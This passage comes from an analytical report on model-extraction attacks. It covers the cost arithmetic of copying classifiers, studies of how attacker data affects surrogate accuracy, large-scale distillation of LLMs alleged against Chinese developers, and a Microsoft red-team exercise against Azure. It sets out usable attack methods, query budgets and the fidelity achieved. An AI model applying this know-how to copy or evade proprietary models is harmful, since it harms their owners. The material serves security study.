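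A data-free attack with 20 million synthetic queries therefore saves money only if each answer costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attacker who sends 3,000 real photographs, 5% of the set, breaks even at $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 per answer. (The paper names Google as the labeller here but uses Amazon's total. With Google's total, the break-even prices would be $0.0001 and $0.67.) Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction would have been just low enough for the data-free attack, but at $0.001 per query the attack would cost $20,000. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an attack with too many queries becomes unprofitable.

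The $0.80 figure overstates the attacker's gain. It holds only if 3,000 photographs are enough for a good copy, but in the paper's experiments even 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images gave a copy far less accurate than the target. Five percent was enough only on two easier tasks, reading house numbers and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacker could also have Amazon label the same 3,000 photographs for $120 rather than pay $2,400, so an answer from the target is worth at most four cents to this attacker, whatever the owner spent.

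The price of a label is a rough estimate. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists a charge for each item reviewed plus the cost of labour, and recommends having several people label each item. If labels cost three times as much, all the break-even prices triple.

A cost comparison that leaves out training understates what the attacker saves, sometimes by a lot. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) copied a general-purpose model for network-shaped data that had taken 56 hours to train on a graphics processor. Training the largest surrogate took about five minutes, or 0.15% of that time. The target returned embeddings, long lists of numbers that describe each input, which gave the attacker much more information than labels would have. At $3 an hour, the saving is only about $168, but the same proportion would be worth millions of dollars for a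 model that cost millions to train.

### What unfamiliar inputs reveal

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and divides the plane along the line $y=\alpha x$. Customers only send points with $x$ between 20 and 80. The attacker can query any $x$ from 0 to 100 but doesn't know which part of that range customers use. If the same line runs through the whole range, the only unknown is $\alpha$. Two points are enough to find it, and points outside the customers' range work as well as points inside.

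If the owner replaces the line below 20 and above 80 with two unrelated lines, each with its own slope and height, the attacker has five unknowns to find and needs at least six points. With two unrelated lines in each outer region, there are nine unknowns and the attacker needs ten points. Customers notice no difference, and an attacker who knew the range they use could still manage with two points.

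Shafran and colleagues use this example to explain why knowing the data can matter more than choosing queries cleverly. They also estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the useful region of their CIFAR-10 model, but this estimate deserves little weight because it depends heavily on a setting called the temperature. They counted an image as in-distribution if the model was more than 90% confident about it after they raised the temperature, which makes the model less confident. At the normal temperature, 59% of random images passed.

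The experiments are better evidence. They used two targets, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs and a language model that the researchers had trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Both targets returned a probability for every class, which helps the attacker. The simplest attacker queried only a random share of the target's own training inputs and trained a copy on the answers.

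| Inputs the attacker has | Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training set | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% of the training set | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Other attackers added unrelated inputs until they had sent as many queries as the original training set had examples. These inputs helped most when the attacker had few of the original training images. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, adding images of random noise gave a copy with 47.24% accuracy, and adding photographs of house numbers gave 75.33%, even though none of the CIFAR-10 categories is a number. With 50% of the training images, no added inputs improved accuracy by more than 1.4%.

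Shafran and colleagues suspected that house numbers can teach a surrogate about dogs and trucks because a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs still carry information about familiar ones, as with the single straight line. To test this, they built a hybrid target that gives useless answers to unfamiliar inputs. If the original model's confidence about a query is above a threshold, the target returns that model's answer. Otherwise, a second module finds which of 50 stored reference points the image most resembles and returns believable probabilities for a wrong category. These wrong answers are consistent enough for a surrogate to learn, and the surrogates in the test learned them.

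Against the hybrid, the attacker's accuracy fell towards that of an attacker who had sent no extra queries, and sometimes below it. The drop was smaller on MNLI when the extra inputs were Wikipedia sentences or strings of random words, because these share so much vocabulary with the real data that the target was confident about them too.

From this, Shafran and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot reduce both the data and the queries they need unless the answers to unfamiliar inputs are informative. That condition matters because the unmodified target in their experiments did give informative answers to such inputs. The hybrid would be a poor product. With the threshold at 90%, it gave false answers to 15.9% of genuine test photographs, and its accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 84.1%. At 95%, accuracy dropped to 60.4%. Shafran and colleagues present it as a measuring tool, not a defence.

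### The target as a labelling service

Shafran and colleagues trained surrogates on the same in-distribution inputs with three kinds of labels: the target's full probabilities, its top answer alone, and the true labels from the dataset. The three gave nearly equal accuracy, and with 30% of the training images, the surrogates also learned at about the same speed. The researchers therefore call the target a "labeling oracle". For an attacker who already has plenty of in-distribution inputs, it is a substitute for a labelling company, worth using only if it is cheaper.

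Attackers with poor data did better when the model returned probabilities instead of labels alone. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images plus noise, accuracy rose from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the images plus noise, it rose by only 1.25 points. Hiding the probabilities therefore mainly hinders the attackers who know least about the data.

### How realistic are the attacks?

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) had already examined the assumptions behind one attack, Knockoff nets, in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. The attack queries the target with ordinary photographs from a public collection, whatever the target's task. Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public set of 1.2 million, to five image classifiers that returned a probability for every class.

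| Task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 species of bird | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

Most of these copies are good, but the conditions were favourable. Both the targets and the copies started from networks already trained on ImageNet. When Atli and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign model that was trained from scratch and was 91.5% accurate, the copy reached only 54.5%. In a further test, when the target returned only labels, the bird copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, although the traffic-sign copy was barely affected. The choice of inputs also mattered, as copies of the other four models scored between 3.9% and 41.9% when the queries were retina scans.

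Atli and colleagues also trained a filter to recognise queries that don't belong to the target's task. It caught at least 93% of the ImageNet queries on four of the five tasks. It cannot work against an attacker with in-distribution inputs, though, because those queries look like a customer's. Atli and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic, since search engines, public datasets and data vendors can supply unlabelled inputs in almost any field, but they did not run the attack. Shafran and colleagues agree with them that in-distribution data makes the attack much stronger, but disagree about how hard it is to get.

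### Attackers who do better with less

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested how much the attacker's data matters when the rest of the attack is well designed. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets and attacked each in 180 ways, varying the surrogate's architecture, the inputs, the number of queries and the method of choosing them. The targets returned only labels, and no attack used more than 45,000 queries. The inputs were CIFAR-10 itself, another set of photographs in the same ten categories (CINIC-10), or synthetic pictures from Stable Diffusion. These are the results for one surrogate architecture against a target with 93.6% accuracy:

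| Inputs | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Similar photographs | 71.3% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic pictures | 66.1% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

These results support Shafran and colleagues on the value of the original data. A thousand original photographs produced a better copy than 45,000 synthetic ones, and 5,000 originals did about as well as 45,000 similar photographs. But an attacker without the owner's data can find similar photographs online, and these gave a copy within about four points of the target.

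With 5,000 originals, the copy here reached 89.1% from labels alone, while Shafran and colleagues reached 79.21% with the same number of images and full probabilities. This is probably mainly because the copy here started from a network already trained on ImageNet. A smaller copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch reached 72.3% with the same 5,000 photographs. Public pre-trained models replace some of the data an attacker would otherwise need. But they also help anyone who trains a model honestly, and at Amazon's price, true labels for those 5,000 photographs would cost $200. The comparison with a labelling company therefore still holds, with smaller sums on both sides.

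The data-free attacker gained the most. When the attacker used the surrogate to help choose which synthetic pictures to send, 10,000 queries produced a copy with 78.5% accuracy. An earlier label-only attack had needed 20 million queries to reach 78.7%. In the cost formula, this reduction raises the break-even price per answer from $0.00012 to $0.24. The copy is still 15 points less accurate than its target, and two other label-only attacks reached 84.5% and 87.9% with 8 million queries each. The attacker must also know the target's categories to generate suitable pictures with Stable Diffusion.

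Some factors that earlier researchers had stressed mattered less here. With 1,000 queries, a smaller network often made a better copy than one with the target's own architecture. Choosing queries cleverly helped most at around 10,000 queries, and sometimes made the copy worse at 1,000 or 5,000. Training the target from scratch did little to protect it, although it had seemed to help in the tests by Atli and colleagues.

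Without original data, an attacker can badly misjudge the copy's accuracy. The copy made with 45,000 synthetic queries scored 95% on held-out synthetic pictures but only 77% on real ones. With the similar photographs, the attacker would have underestimated the copy's accuracy, estimating 71% when it was actually 89%.

### Better targets can be easier to copy

Oliynyk and colleagues also found that surrogates copied the more accurate targets more faithfully. If $A$ is the target's accuracy, $s_c$ the share of its correct answers that the surrogate reproduces and $s_w$ the share of its errors, then

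$$\text{Fidelity} = A\,s_c + (1-A)\,s_w$$

With 45,000 original photographs and matching architectures, the results were:

| Target's accuracy | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
| 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

Surrogates reproduce a target's correct answers much more reliably than its errors, so a target with fewer errors is easier to match. Fidelity tends to stay below the target's accuracy, which Oliynyk and colleagues describe as a limit, but it can go higher. One of their surrogates agreed with the target, which was 91.76% accurate, on 91.95% of test images.

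Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, found a similar pattern using only 5,000 ImageNet photographs and labels. Their surrogate, a large network pretrained by others on 14 million photographs, agreed with a CIFAR-10 target that was 97.61% accurate on 94.28% of test images. It agreed with a weaker target, which was 80.74% accurate, on 73.20%. The stronger target was also built on the same public network as the surrogate, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

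This is also a good result for an attacker with no in-distribution data, but it does not carry over to harder tasks. On 67 types of indoor scene, the same method produced a copy with 59.03% accuracy, compared with the target's 87.39%. Five thousand general photographs include many animals and vehicles, but probably few examples of some indoor scenes, such as bowling alleys.

### Where the cost argument stops

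Shafran and colleagues' argument is strongest where inputs are scarce and labels are cheap. CIFAR-10 is an odd example because they count its photographs as free. When anyone can collect suitable inputs, $cc_a$ is close to zero, and the attacker only needs to check whether the target's answers cost less than labels from someone else. Oliynyk and colleagues say in their review that attacks using inputs from the same field as the owner's may be the most practical kind against image classifiers, but that researchers have studied them least.

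Labels are expensive when they require rare expertise, and Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception to cheap labelling. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), Raj, Swaika and colleagues copied a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They queried it with 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received only labels. The best copy reached 77.05% accuracy, compared with 90.16% for the target and 70.0% and 68.3% for two radiologists. The copy found 90% of the cancers, while the radiologists found 71% and 73%, but it also raised more false alarms than they did.

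The owner's dataset had 1,255 labelled images, and the attacker sent about four times that many queries. By the same formula, ignoring the cost of collecting images, the attack saves money if an answer costs less than a quarter of what an expert charges to label an image. That seems plausible for an automated service. The owner's real costs were probably higher, since it had to obtain scans from 218 patients, while the attacker used free videos. However, the copy is 13 points less accurate.

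Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, used no medical images to copy a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They sent it 1,500 queries based on everyday pictures, which they altered slightly so that the model would describe a wider range of illnesses. On one set of real X-rays, a general-purpose surrogate's score for clinical content rose from 0.3 to 19.4, compared with the target's 26.1. Queries that started from pure noise failed completely. The attacker also lacked medical expertise, but got much of it from the target.

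The formula also doesn't apply to attackers who want fidelity, such as the fraud ring, and Shafran and colleagues leave them out. The ring needs the target's own answers, even if they cost more than correct labels, because correct labels don't reveal the target's mistakes and no labelling company sells that information. Buying those answers may still not help the ring much. In the experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, surrogates with overall fidelity of 90% to 97% reproduced only 21% to 51% of the target's errors. Adversarial examples built against these surrogates fooled the target at most 16% of the time, but the method used makes very small changes, and larger ones would probably work better.

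For the fraud scorer, the most capable attacker is therefore a rival payment company, which has millions of real payments for the target to label. An outsider would first have to obtain realistic payment data. But even the rival cannot just send its old records to a service like Radar, because each query there means attempting a charge. Someone who obtains the owner's training data has both the inputs and the true labels, and can train a model without querying the target.

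## Copying large language models from their answers

A large language model accepts almost any text as a query, so an attacker can write the inputs instead of collecting real ones, such as card payments. Its answers also contain far more than a label, since one reply can hold thousands of words of code or worked mathematics, all usable as training data. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes a form of extraction when someone does it against the owner's terms.

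### Training on another model's text

The attacker collects prompts, such as programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and stores the responses. After discarding the bad ones, the attacker fine-tunes a student on the rest, which means training a model that can already write a little further. The student gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the tokens in the stored responses likely:

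$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the stored response, and $M$ is the number of response tokens in the whole collection. If a response has two tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is $(0.69+2.30)/2 = 1.50$. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.16.

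Such a project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stored answers can be reused to train later models without paying the original model's owner again.

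The teacher's reasoning is the most valuable text to copy. Models like o1 write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a student trained only on final answers learns little about how to reach them. Owners therefore often hide these steps or return only a summary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

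"Distillation" originally referred to a narrower technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and others described in 2015, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, the student learns both numbers, while a text-only interface returns just one of the words. An attacker could estimate the 70% by repeating the query, but would need over 200 repeats to get a typical error of three points for a single position in one text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert therefore prefers to call the current practice training on synthetic data.

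### A capable model, but not a replica

The student begins with its own architecture and weights, which another company may have trained on different text. Fine-tuning makes it more like the teacher on the kinds of prompts the attacker sent, but leaves the rest of its behaviour largely unconstrained. The attacker also has no practical way to recover exact weights from text alone, whereas Carlini and colleagues reconstructed a last layer from token scores. Even fidelity is hard to define, because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt.

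The best public figures come from a case where the teacher's owner did the distilling. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1, with full access to the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
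|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 stores many more weights than it uses for any one token, so the large student is much smaller than the table suggests. The student scores within three points of R1 on MATH but more than nine points below it on GPQA. These task accuracies don't show whether the student makes the same mistakes as R1.

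Copying of this kind looked much less promising in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters liked the results, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its ability. Increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement in a model with 13 billion weights.

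The training text has changed since then. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* compares Stanford Alpaca, which had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023, with OpenThoughts 3, which had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in 2025. The average example grew from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000, largely because the newer examples include reasoning. Students also now start from much stronger models, which Gudibande and colleagues had thought would help more than extra imitation.

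The old finding still partly holds. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks they were tuned for but worse elsewhere, especially on questions that require recalling facts. Distilled models also still pick up the original's style. Lambert thinks that training on Claude's text is why some Chinese models say they are Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic.

### The accusations

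In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Coding and the use of software tools were the main targets. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

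The numbers grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with these counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
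| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected rather than to produce new training text. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Some developers had Claude write tasks or grade other models' answers. Anthropic identified the companies from its own records, such as network addresses and account data, which outsiders cannot check.

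The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement".

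Some of the advisory's details cannot be right as written. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only three of the twelve, all versions of GPT-4, were available. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, of which DeepSeek released several, but the advisory dates R1 to early 2025.

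The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also doubtful. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. Lambert thinks that was too late for Fable 5 to have had much effect, because fine-tuning on collected answers is an early step in a long process. These errors don't disprove the broader accusation, which Anthropic's counts support independently, but they make the advisory weak evidence about which model contributed to which.

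### The legal position

The accusers accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the secrecy, the scale and the breach of their terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but Reuters reports that distillation is not illegal. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that US export controls did not cover it either.

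At talks in Chengdu, China, in July 2026, US officials warned that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. Opening accounts with stolen cards or access keys, which Anthropic also alleges, is much easier to call a crime than distillation.

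*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on Anthropic's February accusations against the three companies. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against them at the time. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had allegedly downloaded without permission.

### How much distillation contributes

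A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The three agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation played a central role. Those features are good evidence that the companies valued the answers, but they don't show how good the companies' models would have been without them.

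Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests with little confidence that distillation can reduce the computation needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. With a threefold saving, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would compete as if it had three tenths. The saving can be far greater for a narrow skill. On MATH, models distilled from R1 did as well as models whose initial training had used orders of magnitude more computation.

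The evidence behind the broader estimate is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit. Epoch AI also cites GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from a larger model. Human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to it only about 56% of the time, although the gap is wider on some benchmarks.

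The main argument for a smaller effect is that much of a model's skill at coding and mathematics now comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so stored answers from another model are of little direct use. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mostly gives this stage a better starting point. DeepSeek had already shown that this start was optional by training one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient.

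Lambert reached a similar conclusion in February. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese developers' results. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That judgement may no longer apply, because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks.

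Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports tighter controls on exporting chips to China. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both work on models trained partly on other models' outputs. Others who give no estimate of their own also disagree. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls the influence "plausibly significant".

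Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Learning from models already on sale could explain the lag, but so could having less computing power. Cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models would be a better test of how much copying contributes. Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts that this would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent developers most. Nobody has yet run that test properly. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers had switched to Google's models.

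### An illustrative bill

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report produced 4,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million. That makes 64 billion tokens and a bill of $960,000. It leaves out the charge for the prompts, which can be large when they contain long documents or code. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which raises the bill considerably:

| Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Bill |
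|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 4,000 | 64 billion | $960,000 |
| 16 million | 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million |
| 16 million | 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba) | 4,000 | 604 billion | $9.1 million |

The companies may have paid less than this. The three agencies say the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and charges for using a stolen access key go to someone else.

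Developers rarely publish what a current model costs to train. The best-known figure is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3, which covers the computing for its final training run. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, even 100 billion tokens would add only $1.5 million. The cost of experiments is probably a bigger omission, since Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

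Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, o1 would have cost around $56 million to train, and the $960,000 bill is less than 2% of that. Leading models from 2026 may well have cost more.

The two sums pay for different things, and the answers are useless without a student model to train. Fine-tuning the student is cheap. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training a student with 32 billion weights on 64 billion tokens once would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations and cost roughly $17,000 at the same rate. The expensive parts are the student's initial training, which the attacker can avoid by downloading an open model, and the reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

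Getting the same answers from people would cost far more. Each 4,000-token response from the model costs six cents, and an expert paid $50 an hour would have to write it in about four seconds to match that price. An attacker can therefore save a lot by copying long, expert answers, even though Shafran and colleagues argued that copying a classifier's labels saves little because a labelling company sells the same thing cheaply. The Zyphra researcher describes Western developers paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and says that distilling from a model is vastly cheaper.

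### Why this is the strongest case against the claim

By Anthropic's account, well-funded companies with skilled engineers sent Claude, a competitor's model, some 200 million queries. They risked bans and public exposure, and continued after Anthropic closed their accounts. They would have had little reason to do this if stealing files were usually easier. They could also buy much of what they wanted through the interface, because Claude returns finished work on any task a rival chooses, whereas a rival learns little from a fraud score. The rival's copy only needs to perform those tasks accurately.

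This evidence is biased, though, because owners can count queries more easily than stolen files. The campaigns show that querying is practical on a huge scale, but not how often the same companies tried to obtain files or succeeded.

Anthropic says that some developers also bought stored conversations from resellers, who often record exchanges between their customers and US models without the customers' knowledge. Those recordings are logged outputs, so this part of the training text came from pipeline artifacts rather than the companies' own queries.

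## What exposed training data and featurization code give an attacker

Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The service uses a machine-learning model to decide which physical computer will run each requested program. Hyrum Anderson, who worked on machine-learning security at Microsoft, presented the exercise at a conference in February 2021, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes it.

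The team started with an ordinary login, assuming a real attacker could get one through phishing or a reused password. They found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the stage that collected it. This was enough to build what Anderson called a "poor man's" copy of the model, which he thought was probably not identical to the original. They used it to work out which requests would make the service put too much work on one computer. They then made those requests from a different account and ran programs that used a lot of memory and processor time, which cut off other programs on the same computer.

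The copy only had to predict which requests would overload a computer, so its other errors did not matter. Working offline also reduced the risk of detection, since the team did not know how the live model was logged or monitored.

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an Azure exercise somewhat differently. According to MITRE, the team used a valid account to find and copy both the training data and the model file, searched offline for inputs the model would get wrong, and used them on the live service. An early version of the catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, also mentions a model file and lists Anderson's group at Microsoft as the source. AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), a short entry based on MITRE's case, mentions copied data but no model file.

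Dark Reading and MITRE are probably describing the same exercise, but neither refers to the other's account. A team that had the production model file would have had little reason to build an inferior copy. The file may have been outdated or incomplete, MITRE's record may use the term loosely, or there may have been two exercises. Anderson's account is more detailed and supports the narrower conclusion that data and some knowledge of how the owner collected it were enough.

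This is only one exercise, and the team began with a login, so it doesn't show how hard a login is to get. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, concluded that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue more generally that real attackers prefer simple tactics, but this is not independent support because Anderson co-wrote the paper.

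### Retraining on the owner's data

An attacker with the training data can train a model much as the owner did. The attacker needs the labels, which are often stored in the same table as the inputs, and the featurization code, unless the table already contains the finished features. Training also requires computing power and settings such as the model's architecture and how far each training step moves the weights.

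Exposed training code would save an attacker much of the search for the right architecture and settings, which Jagielski and colleagues say often costs more than training the final model. They mention a Google model with 340 million weights that cost $61,000 in hardware per training run.

Without the code, the attacker can hold back some of the data, train a model on the rest with each combination of settings, and keep the model that does best on the held-back data. Trying five values for each of three settings takes 125 runs. If a run takes two hours on a machine that rents for $3 an hour, the search costs $750. Tramèr and colleagues note that owners typically choose such settings from a default range, which makes them easier to guess.

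The attacker can also use the held-back data to reliably estimate the copy's accuracy. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, attackers who had only synthetic pictures lacked a reliable estimate.

Training data is valuable even without its labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested an attacker who had all of the target's training images but had to ask the target for labels. In ordinary training, the attacker uses only the images that the target has labelled. A method called MixMatch also uses the others, by having the model guess their labels and training it on the guesses. These are the copies' accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers:

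| Images labelled by the target | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 79.25% | 95.82% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 89.47% | 96.87% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 94.25% | 97.07% |
| The target itself | 95.75% | 95.75% | 97.36% | 97.36% |

Training using MixMatch with 250 labels produced a better copy than ordinary training with 4,000. A labelling company would charge $10 for 250 labels, at four cents each, so removing the labels from an exposed set of everyday photographs would protect the owner very little. Removing them from payment records would help more, because nobody can tell whether a payment was fraudulent just by looking at it.

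### Why retraining gives accuracy more readily than fidelity

Each training run produces a slightly different neural network, even on the same data. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Graphics chips also add variation because they do many sums at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the order can change the result, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training repeats such sums billions of times, and the small differences can grow until an input near the boundary between two classes gets a different answer.

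Jagielski and colleagues measured this on pictures of clothing, with ten runs for each combination of fixed and random settings. The full results show how often the models agreed:

| Inputs | Starting weights and order both fixed | Only order fixed | Only starting weights fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
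| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Fixing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data didn't help. Fixing both hardly changed agreement on test pictures but raised it by 6.5 points on adversarial examples. Training code that records the random seeds, which determine both, would therefore give an attacker planning evasion some advantage.

The test accuracy of about 90% limits how many of the target's mistakes a retrained copy can share. Suppose the target and the copy are each right on exactly 900 of 1,000 pictures and give different answers on 66. If exactly one is right in each disagreement, each must be right in 33 of them because their totals are equal, so the copy repeats 67 of the target's 100 errors. If both are wrong in every disagreement, the copy repeats only 34. The copy is 90% accurate in both cases, which is enough for a thief who wants a working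 model, but a fraud ring looking for the target's mistakes would get only about a third to two thirds of them.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports that an attacker with all the training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity. That figure presumably comes from the clothing experiment, and it is not a general limit, because one of the surrogates that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on original CIFAR-10 photographs agreed with its target more than 93.4% of the time.

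An attacker who can also query the target can improve fidelity by training on the target's answers instead of the true labels. Jagielski and colleagues used 1.3 million public photographs to copy the classifier with 193 million weights. Their larger copy had a fidelity of 95.11% when trained on the true labels and 96.24% when trained on the target's answers, on a lenient measure that considers a model's five most likely answers. Having both the data and query access is therefore somewhat better than having only the data, at least for the fraud ring.

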